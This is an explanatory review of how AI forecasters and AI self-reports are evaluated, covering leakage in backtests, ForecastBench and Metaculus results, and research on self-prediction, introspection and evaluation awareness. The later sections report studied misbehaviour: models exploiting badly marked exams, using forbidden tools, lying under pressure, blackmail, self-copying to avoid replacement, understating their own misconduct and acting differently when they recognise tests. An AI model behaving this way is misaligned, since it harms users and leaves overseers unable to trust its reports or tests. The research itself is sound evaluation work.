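Paleka and colleagues give an example from a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may not be a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

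The safest approach is to test a model only on events from after its release. But for a new model, this leaves few questions, all about the near future.

Many testers instead compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff, and suspect leakage if the earlier scores are better. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, made a similar comparison of five leading models, using only questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised the answers, yet four of the five did significantly better on the older questions. A model's knowledge becomes outdated, so it has a legitimate advantage on events soon after its cutoff.

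Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone can't distinguish this advantage from leakage, however many questions the tester uses. She needs outside information, such as the scores of a second model whose knowledge goes stale in the same way but which can't have seen the answers. She can also look for a sudden jump in errors at a known cutoff, since knowledge should go stale gradually. With these methods, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five models had looked suspicious on the simple comparison, but they found no significant leakage in those models at the cutoffs they tested.

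Even a trace of an outcome in a model's training data can improve its score a lot. Suppose a model would give an event a 60% chance without that trace, and the event happened. Its squared error would be 0.16. If the trace moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the error falls by 0.12 to 0.04, which is three quarters of the reduction that knowing the outcome would give.

### Search results from after the event

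Search engines can restrict results by date, but not reliably. Website owners update old pages without changing the date, and an old article may have new comments or headlines beside it. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo on pages from January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

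Even a page that really is old can hint at later events, because today's search engine decides which old pages to show first. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. This doesn't prove that later events affected the ranking, but a forecaster working in 2018 would probably have seen different results.

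Removing pages that reveal the outcome can also make the test too easy. A page removed because of a later update may originally have contained something misleading that a forecaster at the time would have read. It is better to search copies of pages saved at the time, like the old copies that exposed the hedge funds' revisions. Company accounts should also be the versions available at the time. In 2002, Enron drastically changed its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures.

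### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040, and says he can grade your answer. The answer must be "yes", because in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was "no".

A backtest can contain the same kind of clue. A test run in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knew the date of the test could infer that she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another. They recommend including a question only if the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

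Questions written from old news stories can give away their answers, because news stories mostly report things that happened. One collection included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster who guesses that the question came from a news story can safely answer "yes".

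To see how much such clues helped, the researchers trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this collection and gave it no news. On new multiple-choice questions with four options, it got up to 80% right, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing would get 50%, it got only 55% and 59% right.

Paleka and colleagues show that the forecasters could have used leaks, which is enough to make the results hard to trust. They don't claim to prove that leaks improved any published result.

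### Copying, gambling and unusual questions

A forecaster can score well without seeing leaked outcomes and still be of little use. Many test questions come from prediction markets, so a model that finds the current price can copy it and match the human crowd. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the price and measuring how much its forecast improves on that price.

Some forecasters may also gamble. In one example, a hidden coin toss decides whether a series of other coins will come up heads two thirds or one third of the time. An honest forecaster who doesn't know the result says 50% throughout, for a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who always says 67% averages about 0.22 if he guessed the hidden toss correctly and 0.33 if he didn't. His expected score of 0.28 is worse, but he has about a 50% chance of beating the honest forecaster over a long series. If several gamblers enter and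 bet different ways, one of them will probably win.

An election can affect many political and economic questions in the same way. Testing forecasters over several separate periods makes it harder for one of them to win with a single lucky guess about its result.

The test questions may also differ from those a customer would ask. Paleka and colleagues counted 6,402 questions in the benchmark ForecastBench, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a rival system, criticizes questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. Customers often want to know what will happen *if* they do something. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that earlier AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions.

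Even with suitable questions, an average Brier score can hide the skill a customer needs. Suppose half the questions are even bets and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% on the rest scores 0.125. A second forecaster says 5% for every rare event but scores 0.15 on the even bets, where always saying 50% would score 0.25. His overall score is about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better, but someone who wants warning of rare disasters should hire the first forecaster.

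### The superhuman claim of 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine, built on GPT-4o. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) claimed that it outperformed experienced human forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them. Their evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. According to *AI forecasting bots incoming*, one of these was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024.

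*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research and other work, gives a Brier score of 0.0999 for the bot and 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The bot's score improved to 0.0934 after Platt scaling, which corrects probabilities that are systematically too extreme or too cautious. So the bot beat the crowd only after an adjustment that its developers did not apply to the crowd's forecasts.

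Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, tried a different set of questions and could not reproduce the result. His check was informal and doesn't show which of the original answers leaked, if any did. But a bot that could match a crowd on new questions should have matched it on a second set too.

Other critics questioned the search results. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* knew of no search engine that reliably limits results by date, and wanted to see forecasts of events that had not yet happened before believing the claim. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, also listed backtesting among its concerns about such claims.

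The developers of AIA Forecaster later made a more careful claim. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, their system scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. They checked the search results for leaks and found them in 1.65%. They also tested the system on 64 market questions that were still open, but said these were too few to tell whether it differed from the market.

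### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (2024) avoids leaked outcomes by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and regularly adds new questions. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data series such as share prices and temperatures.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a human comparison in which members of the public and expert forecasters answered 200 questions between them, with each person given 20 at random. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still well ahead of GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101.

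In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The data can't rule out that these systems are as good as the superforecasters, but don't show that any of them is.

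The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but its objection to the old human scores is sound.

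Copying is still possible in a live test. Good Judgment reports a nearly perfect correlation (0.994) between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous post, compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they received. After allowing for the number of forecasters in the benchmark (527), it found none that was clearly better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If this calculation is right, there is no clear evidence that either would add information for someone who can already see the market price.

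### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus runs contests between bots and "Pros", human forecasters it selects for their past accuracy and clear explanations, and it collects new Pro forecasts for each contest. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports on a tournament in early 2026 in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It chose the team of ten bots that faced the Pros by their scores on the other questions, so lucky guesses on the 99 shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team.

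For a yes-or-no event that happens, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 50%, the bots score about 18. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no" instead. Negative averages mean that the Pros did better:

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
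| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If the bots gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 50% probability, a score of −20 means that the Pros gave it about 61%, and a score of −1.25 means that they gave it less than 51%. The spring difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, although nine of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February, when it launched its FutureEval benchmark, that AI systems could overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

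Bots can also exploit the scoring in a live tournament. According to Metaculus, when the answer was a number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, while humans had to draw smooth curves by hand. This raised the bots' scores without any extra knowledge of aircraft, so Metaculus converts such questions when it finds them.

Bots compete directly with the public in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, with other AIs second and fifth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also says that AIs took the top two places. Metaculus (2026) says in a tournament announcement that bots may enter the Cup but can't win prizes. This is consistent with the newspapers' reports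 but doesn't confirm the winner, so anyone relying on the result should check the final standings.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes results like these as closer to exhibition matches than strict tests. One AI winner among hundreds of entrants could be lucky, but three AIs in the top five would be harder to explain by luck if only a small share of the entrants were AIs.

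Hindustan Times also reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Leaked answers can't explain profits on events that hadn't happened yet. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it may be partly luck, like the record of Paulos's investor on the cover of Fortune.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome

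A checker can sometimes find errors without waiting for outcomes, by asking related questions and seeing whether the answers are consistent. For example, an event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year.

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass by June and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. Taking ten percentage points off each gives 60% and 40%. This table adds up the squared errors for both questions:

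| What happens | 70% and 50% | 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| The bill doesn't pass | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The corrected forecasts score better whether or not the bill passes, so the model made a mistake that the checker can find without waiting for the outcome. Someone who bet according to the original forecasts would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the bill passes and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, spending £1.20 to get back £1.

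But consistent answers don't show that a forecaster is accurate. A model that gives the bill a 1% chance of passing and a 99% chance of not passing is consistent. If the bill passes, its squared errors add up to 1.96, far worse than the inconsistent model's 0.34. A developer could also make a model pass this check by adding a step that adjusts every pair of answers to total 100%, which would add no information about the bill.

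Paleka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models were not very consistent. Consistency checks are especially useful for questions about events decades away, which nobody can score yet, and for questions about what a model itself would do. The checker should ask related questions in separate conversations, because a model with access to its first answer can make the second one match.

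## What AI systems say they would do, and what they do

An AI system asked whether it would lie to a customer might answer "I would not do that." This answer is a *self-prediction*, a forecast of the system's own behaviour. A checker can grade it by putting the system in that situation many times and counting how often it lies.

Testing an AI system on long tasks with real tools is slow and expensive, so developers can test only a small share of the situations that a widely used system will meet. Asking the system what it would do costs almost nothing. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined whether a model's own answers can fill the gap. They graded models' predictions about themselves on nine standard tests of behaviour, which cover demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, giving in to a user who is wrong, exploiting a badly marked exam, using forbidden tools,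 breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to a human, lying under pressure, and blackmail or worse in an invented company.

The researchers tested six small and medium-sized language models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested each leading model with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted the two versions as separate entries, making twelve in total. They then compared fifteen ways of predicting what an entry would do, some of which never consult the entry itself.

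### Grading one self-prediction

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. The researchers measured it this way:

1. A model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 exam subjects.
2. Whenever it answers correctly, the user insists that a different option is right.
3. The researchers count how often the model gives up its correct answer.

Each subject is a *condition*, and the model's *rate* for that condition is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. The researchers also ask the model to predict this rate by saying in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, predicted 0% for every subject.

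The main score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores the overall level, so a model that predicts 10%, 20% and 30% when the true rates are 40%, 50% and 60% scores 1. The researchers report errors of level separately. They assign a correlation of 0 to a model that predicts the same rate for every condition, since its predictions don't distinguish risky conditions from safe ones.

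Even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates depend partly on chance. If a model gives up 30% of its correct answers in the long run, the rate measured from 20 answers will typically be off by about ten percentage points. The *noise ceiling* is the correlation a perfect forecaster could expect with rates this noisy. If the long-run rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, the ceiling is about 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for each model on each evaluation and left out cases where it was below 0.71, because the noise in those cases outweighs the real differences.

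They also held out some conditions. They used 34 of the exam subjects to choose wordings and settings, wrote down their expectations, and then scored the other 23 once. Across the study, nine of their thirteen expectations held, one held in part and three failed. In one of the failures, models had seemed better at predicting themselves than at predicting other models on two evaluations, an apparent sign of self-knowledge, but this advantage disappeared on the held-out conditions. Without those conditions, the researchers might have mistaken luck for self-knowledge, much as investors mistook it for skill in the incubated funds.

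### Is the answer about this model?

This table gives average correlations on the held-out conditions:

| Prediction | Information used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's, about itself | a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's, about AI agents in general | a description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model's, about itself | its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model's, about it | the same rates | 0.28 |
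| The model's, about itself | the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's, about AI agents in general | the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models', each about itself | the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | their test results | 0.53 |

A model's predictions of its own behavior are nearly useless when it has only a description of the situation. Giving it the exact questions raises the correlation between its predictions and its behavior to 0.24, which in a single evaluation would account for about 6% of the variation between conditions.

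A model can predict its own behaviour fairly well by knowing how AI assistants usually behave, so the 0.24 alone doesn't show even modest self-knowledge. Clara could likewise predict most players' choices in Newcomb's problem without knowing anything about them individually. The other rows test for this. Replacing "you" with "capable AI agents in general" did not make the predictions worse. It may not have made them better either, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance.

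The 0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several predictions, which cancels out some of their errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. On average, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's.

When Claude Sonnet 4 read another model's measured rates, it predicted the model's remaining rates better than the model itself did from the same figures. Claude Sonnet 4 may just be better at reading data, so the researchers also had six models read one another's records. The models predicted no better from their own records than from another model's.

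The average behaviour of other models predicted best of all, but it isn't quite a rival to asking, because somebody must already have tested those models under the same conditions. It also fails when models differ a lot. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is peculiar to it as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. It was only about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. A model that can't predict its exam results better than other models can has therefore missed very little.

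The share was about 97% for breaking the airline's rules in an evaluation where the model plays a booking agent and a customer presses it to do something the rules forbid. The average of other models did not help predict behavior here (−0.09), so a model that knew its own tendencies could have done much better. Models scored 0.11 when they were shown the opening of the conversation. But a long conversation is hard to forecast from its opening, and this part of the test had only seven conditions, so the low score doesn't prove that the models lack self-knowledge.

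The models show some small signs of self-knowledge. After allowing for the average behaviour of other models, self-predictions made from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, which is unlikely to be chance. The correlation may instead come from knowledge of the questions, if a model notices something in them that the other models' average doesn't reflect.

Larger models may give better self-reports, but the evidence doesn't establish this. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the leading models' self-reports were better than the smaller models' by 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17.

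### "I would never do that"

In the forbidden-tools evaluation, a model works on a task under growing pressure and can use either a safe tool or an equally effective forbidden one. All twelve entries predicted that they would never use the forbidden tool. Three were right on the held-out conditions, and the other nine underestimated their use of it by 42 percentage points on average. Well-behaved and badly behaved models both deny that they would use the tool, so the denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and could not have helped a checker pick out the three accurate entries.

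On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models also predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was nine points when they were given the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves than for others.

Blandfort and Pawar therefore prefer the question about agents in general, which removes most of the understatement but isn't always more accurate. On the badly marked exam, predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high, while self-predictions were only two points too low. Across all the evaluations, when predictions were based only on a description, the average error was 27 points for predictions about agents in general and 25 for self-predictions. The advantage of asking about agents in general is that the errors are less biased towards predicting innocent behaviour,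 which matters if you are trying to find out about a danger.

These low predictions are not necessarily attempts to deceive. In another experiment, when the six smaller models predicted their own behavior from a description, 72% of their predictions were exactly zero, compared with 49% when they were asked about AI agents in general. The researchers think models answer "would you" by stating a policy, but answer a question about a typical assistant by estimating a frequency. People also state a policy instead of a frequency when they answer "how often do you speed?" with "I don't".

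The models' denials got worse when the behaviour was described more explicitly. On the badly marked exam, that behaviour is choosing an answer the model believes is wrong in order to earn more points. One Gemini model predicted a rate of 75% from a vague description and 0% from an explicit one. A DeepSeek model's prediction fell from 44% to 8%.

The researchers also borrowed a method that pollsters use for embarrassing questions. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in. They could then estimate the rate of a sensitive behaviour by comparing the counts with and without it on the list, so the model never had to admit to it. The estimates did not correlate with behaviour. Rewriting the question in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, produced useful answers from one model on one evaluation but not from the others they tried.

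It worked better to ask the model in which of two situations it would be more likely to misbehave. These comparisons had a correlation of 0.22, the best result from descriptions alone. A model can answer them without admitting to any particular rate of misbehavior, though its answers may still draw on general knowledge of AI assistants.

### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for correctly predicting its own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models to predict theirs by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. They gave each model sample questions and the rate at which it had answered "yes" to such questions.

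They then tested it on the habit of saying yes, which differs a lot between models. This habit is measured as how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. On new kinds of question, the correlation between the predicted and measured habit rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Models can learn to predict themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. Llama's behaviour shifted by 27 percentage points on average, and Gemma's by five. A model that learns from its old record may describe what it used to do, so the tester has to measure its behaviour again after training.

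Training can also raise a model's self-prediction score by making its behaviour more typical. After its training, Llama predicted its own demographic bias better, with the correlation rising by 0.22. But the average behaviour of other models, which had not been changed, also became a better predictor of Llama, with that correlation rising by 0.13. Llama's shift towards typical behaviour may explain more than half of its apparent gain in self-knowledge. Overall, the training did not carry over well to other evaluations or to other ways of asking.

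One remedy for an outdated record is to keep correcting the model's reports against its current state as it learns. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, does this with reports about a model's inner workings. Some models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to a few of them. Geiping asks a model which expert a particular layer ranked highest for the word "cat". With 256 experts, a random guess is right once in 256 times. Anyone with access to the computation can look up the answer, so a checker can grade every report. He reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities. But knowing which expert handled a word doesn't obviously help predict whether the model will break an airline's rules.

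### The case for self-knowledge

Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict features of their own replies, and concluded that a model has access to information about itself that outsiders lack. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that models can describe behaviour they learned in training. When Blandfort and Pawar tried Binder's kind of training on Llama, its reports about demographic bias became more accurate, but only to the extent that its behaviour had become more typical.

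Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found signs of self-knowledge in models without any special training. They set four kinds of task:

- predicting, say, the fifth word of a reply without first writing it
- predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model will choose after reasoning about it
- working out which of five wordings of a question led to a given reply
- writing clues from which a fresh copy of the model can guess a secret word

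On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, a result like this would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

This conflicts with Blandfort and Pawar less than it seems to. Naphade and colleagues mostly asked about a single reply to a prompt the model could see. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often something would happen across many situations. They suggest that the computation producing a reply already contains information about that reply, but no single computation contains the model's rate over hundreds of conversations.

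A model's better score on its own replies may not show self-knowledge, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. Two copies of a chess program could predict each other's moves perfectly by working out what they would play themselves, even though neither contains any information about chess programs. Similarly, a model can predict the fifth word of its reply by starting to work out the reply. This explanation applies especially to the clue game, because the fresh copy makes the same associations as the model that wrote the clues.

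Siyuan Song and colleagues raised this objection in 2025, arguing that the fair comparison is with an outsider nearly identical to the model. Geiping cites their finding that models had no privileged access to themselves when asked about their understanding of language.

Blandfort and Pawar gave models exam questions and asked each to predict how another named model would do. The predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the named model's results and 0.28 with the predicting model's own. The models seem to have tried the questions themselves and reported how hard the questions were.

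One experiment by Naphade and colleagues partly answers the objection. They recorded what GPT-5.2 chose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning at length. They also asked it to choose immediately, and to predict immediately what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were, so GPT-5.2 wasn't just reporting its first reaction. But being asked to predict its reasoned choice may simply have made it answer more carefully, as a person might if asked what they would think after sleeping on it.

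Someone who only wants a correct forecast needn't care whether it comes from self-knowledge or from resemblance, unless the model can't try out the situation in advance. A task that takes days and depends on what other people do is one example.

### Changing a model's state to test its report

A researcher can avoid the resemblance problem by changing something inside the model and seeing whether its report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. He recorded Claude's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text. He used the difference to represent "all caps" and added it to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

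In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought connected with loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. When Lindsey injected nothing, it reported nothing unusual. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time when he injected the thought at a suitable layer and strength.

Lindsey sets four requirements for a model's report about its own state. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must run inside the model rather than through text the model has already written, and the model must represent the fact that it is in that state. The fourth requirement matters because an injection that merely pushes a model to say "love" may also make it say "I am thinking about love". Lindsey has only indirect evidence that his models meet this requirement.

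Another of his experiments shows that a report can depend on an inner state and still mislead. He put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected a representation of "bread" into the earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional.

These experiments are the best evidence that some reports depend on what is going on inside the model. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and warns that models may add invented details to a correct report. He tested reports about a model's present state, not predictions such as whether it will cheat next month.

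### Questionnaires and agents

In many safety tests, testers describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do or what would be right. But companies increasingly use models as *agents*, connected to software that lets them read files, send messages and run commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that answers to such test questions are a poor guide to what an agent does.

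In one example, a model fills in a questionnaire which states that its company will replace it tomorrow, and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid this. A real agent might find the same news in an email, among others about lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip. It would have to notice for itself that the email mattered, and could respond with any command available to it, rather than choosing between two actions. The model's answer to the questionnaire might be sincere in every sense that applies to a model, and still not predict what the agent does after reading the email.

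Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that how well such answers carry over to agents is an open empirical question. Blandfort and Pawar tested a related explanation for their own poor results. A model that reads only a short description might imagine different situations from the ones in the evaluation, and predict correctly for those. They had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured behaviour in them. The predictions fitted the new scenarios better for demographic bias, as the explanation implies, but not for sycophancy, the badly marked exam or the airline's rules.

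Questions about preferences have a similar weakness. Blandfort and Pawar cite *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), by Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, among studies finding that stated preferences or values can predict behaviour in particular settings. They object that this literature doesn't check whether a generic description of an AI assistant would have predicted the behaviour as well.

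Other studies found gaps between models' preferences and their behaviour. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers suggested more concern for other people and the environment than their choices in games, which favoured their own payoff. The study notes that a choice also reflects how well a model makes decisions, so a selfish move may be a mistake rather than a preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also describes such a gap, but allows that future models, or models in settings it did not test, might pursue their preferences.

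Some of the gap might come from asking about morally loaded subjects. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from Siyuan Song's) looked at everyday working habits instead. For example, when a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several. The researchers defined 23 such habits and recorded them as models worked through 86 everyday tasks, three times each. They then asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour.

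On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour for 50.9% of the habits. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached 69.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 34.8%. Random answers would have matched 33.3%, so the reports contain some information, but that is an easy standard to beat. Different models have similar habits, with an average similarity of 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical. Guessing that a model does what most other models do might therefore match its behaviour more often than asking it would. Some mismatches may also be measurement errors, since another model classified the behaviour and agreed with human judges in only 84% of cases.

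Models have habits of their own that they could report. When the researchers compiled a profile of a model from half of the tasks and looked for the most similar profile from the other half, it belonged to the same model 90% of the time. A record of what a model did on some everyday tasks is therefore a good guide to what it does on others.

### How far to trust a self-prediction

Self-predictions deserve some trust when they concern a short reply to a prompt the model can see in full. These are also the predictions you need least, because you can ask for the reply and read it. Trained self-reports can also be accurate if someone measured the model's behaviour again after training and you ask only about the kind of thing it was tested on.

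We don't yet have good reason to trust a model's general statements about how it would behave in a long or unusual task. If the model predicts 0% for every situation, you also can't correct its predictions afterwards, as you could with a badly calibrated rain forecast, because they don't distinguish one case from another.

When direct testing is impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behaviour of a similar model, or showing the model the exact situation and asking how AI agents in general would act. Their evidence comes from nine public evaluations, and they used reasoning models only at a low setting. They could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, or tell whether the best-behaved models had recognised they were being tested.

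A model's behaviour in a scenario that merely looks similar is not a reliable guide to its behaviour in the real evaluation. The researchers had another model invent test scenarios from each description, and behaviour in these scenarios correlated only weakly with behaviour in the real evaluation (0.14 on average). The correlation was much higher (0.56) for the evaluation set in an invented company, where models could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die, but it fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer also saw the original emails. The scenarios written with those emails looked like the original inbox but seldom recreated the pressure. In the original scenario in which someone could die, some models chose the harmful action up to 85% of the time, but models behaved well in nearly all the copies.

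## When an AI system is tested, and when it reports what it did

A model can behave well in a thousand safety tests and still behave badly with customers if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. An auditor could confirm that the model passed every test without learning how it behaves when nobody is testing it.

The user of an AI agent faces a similar problem. The agent usually ends with a message such as "All tests pass", and a user who reads nothing else has only the agent's own account of its work.

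### Measuring evaluation awareness

The easiest way to check whether a model suspects it is being tested is to read what it writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes remark that the situation looks like a test. Such remarks can become much more common during training. In an experimental training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

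Developers describe more recent models in system cards, the reports they publish with a new model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Transformer, a news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra writes out less of its reasoning. OpenAI also tracks a broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, which its researchers call *metagaming*.

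These rates need a baseline from ordinary conversations, where a model may also wonder whether it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a model called Beam. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its developers' safety tests as in real use; the exception was a test of attempts to get around its safeguards. The report warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

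Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched the activations of six openly available models for unspoken awareness of being tested. In every model they found a pattern that separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness, and the pattern hardly predicted which replies did. Test questions differ from ordinary messages in subject and style, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences.

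A third method is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors.

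Asking a model whether a conversation is a test should give an upper limit on how often it recognises tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. But this assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The score also depends on the choice of transcripts. All the models were more likely to classify a conversation as real if Claude had written the replies, so a tester who took all her real conversations from Claude could make other models look better at recognising tests than they are.

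### What models do when they recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, worse because it concludes that nothing real is at stake, or the same as it would have anyway.

The evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which remarks about being tested had little effect on behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the activations linked to test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that detecting a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially.

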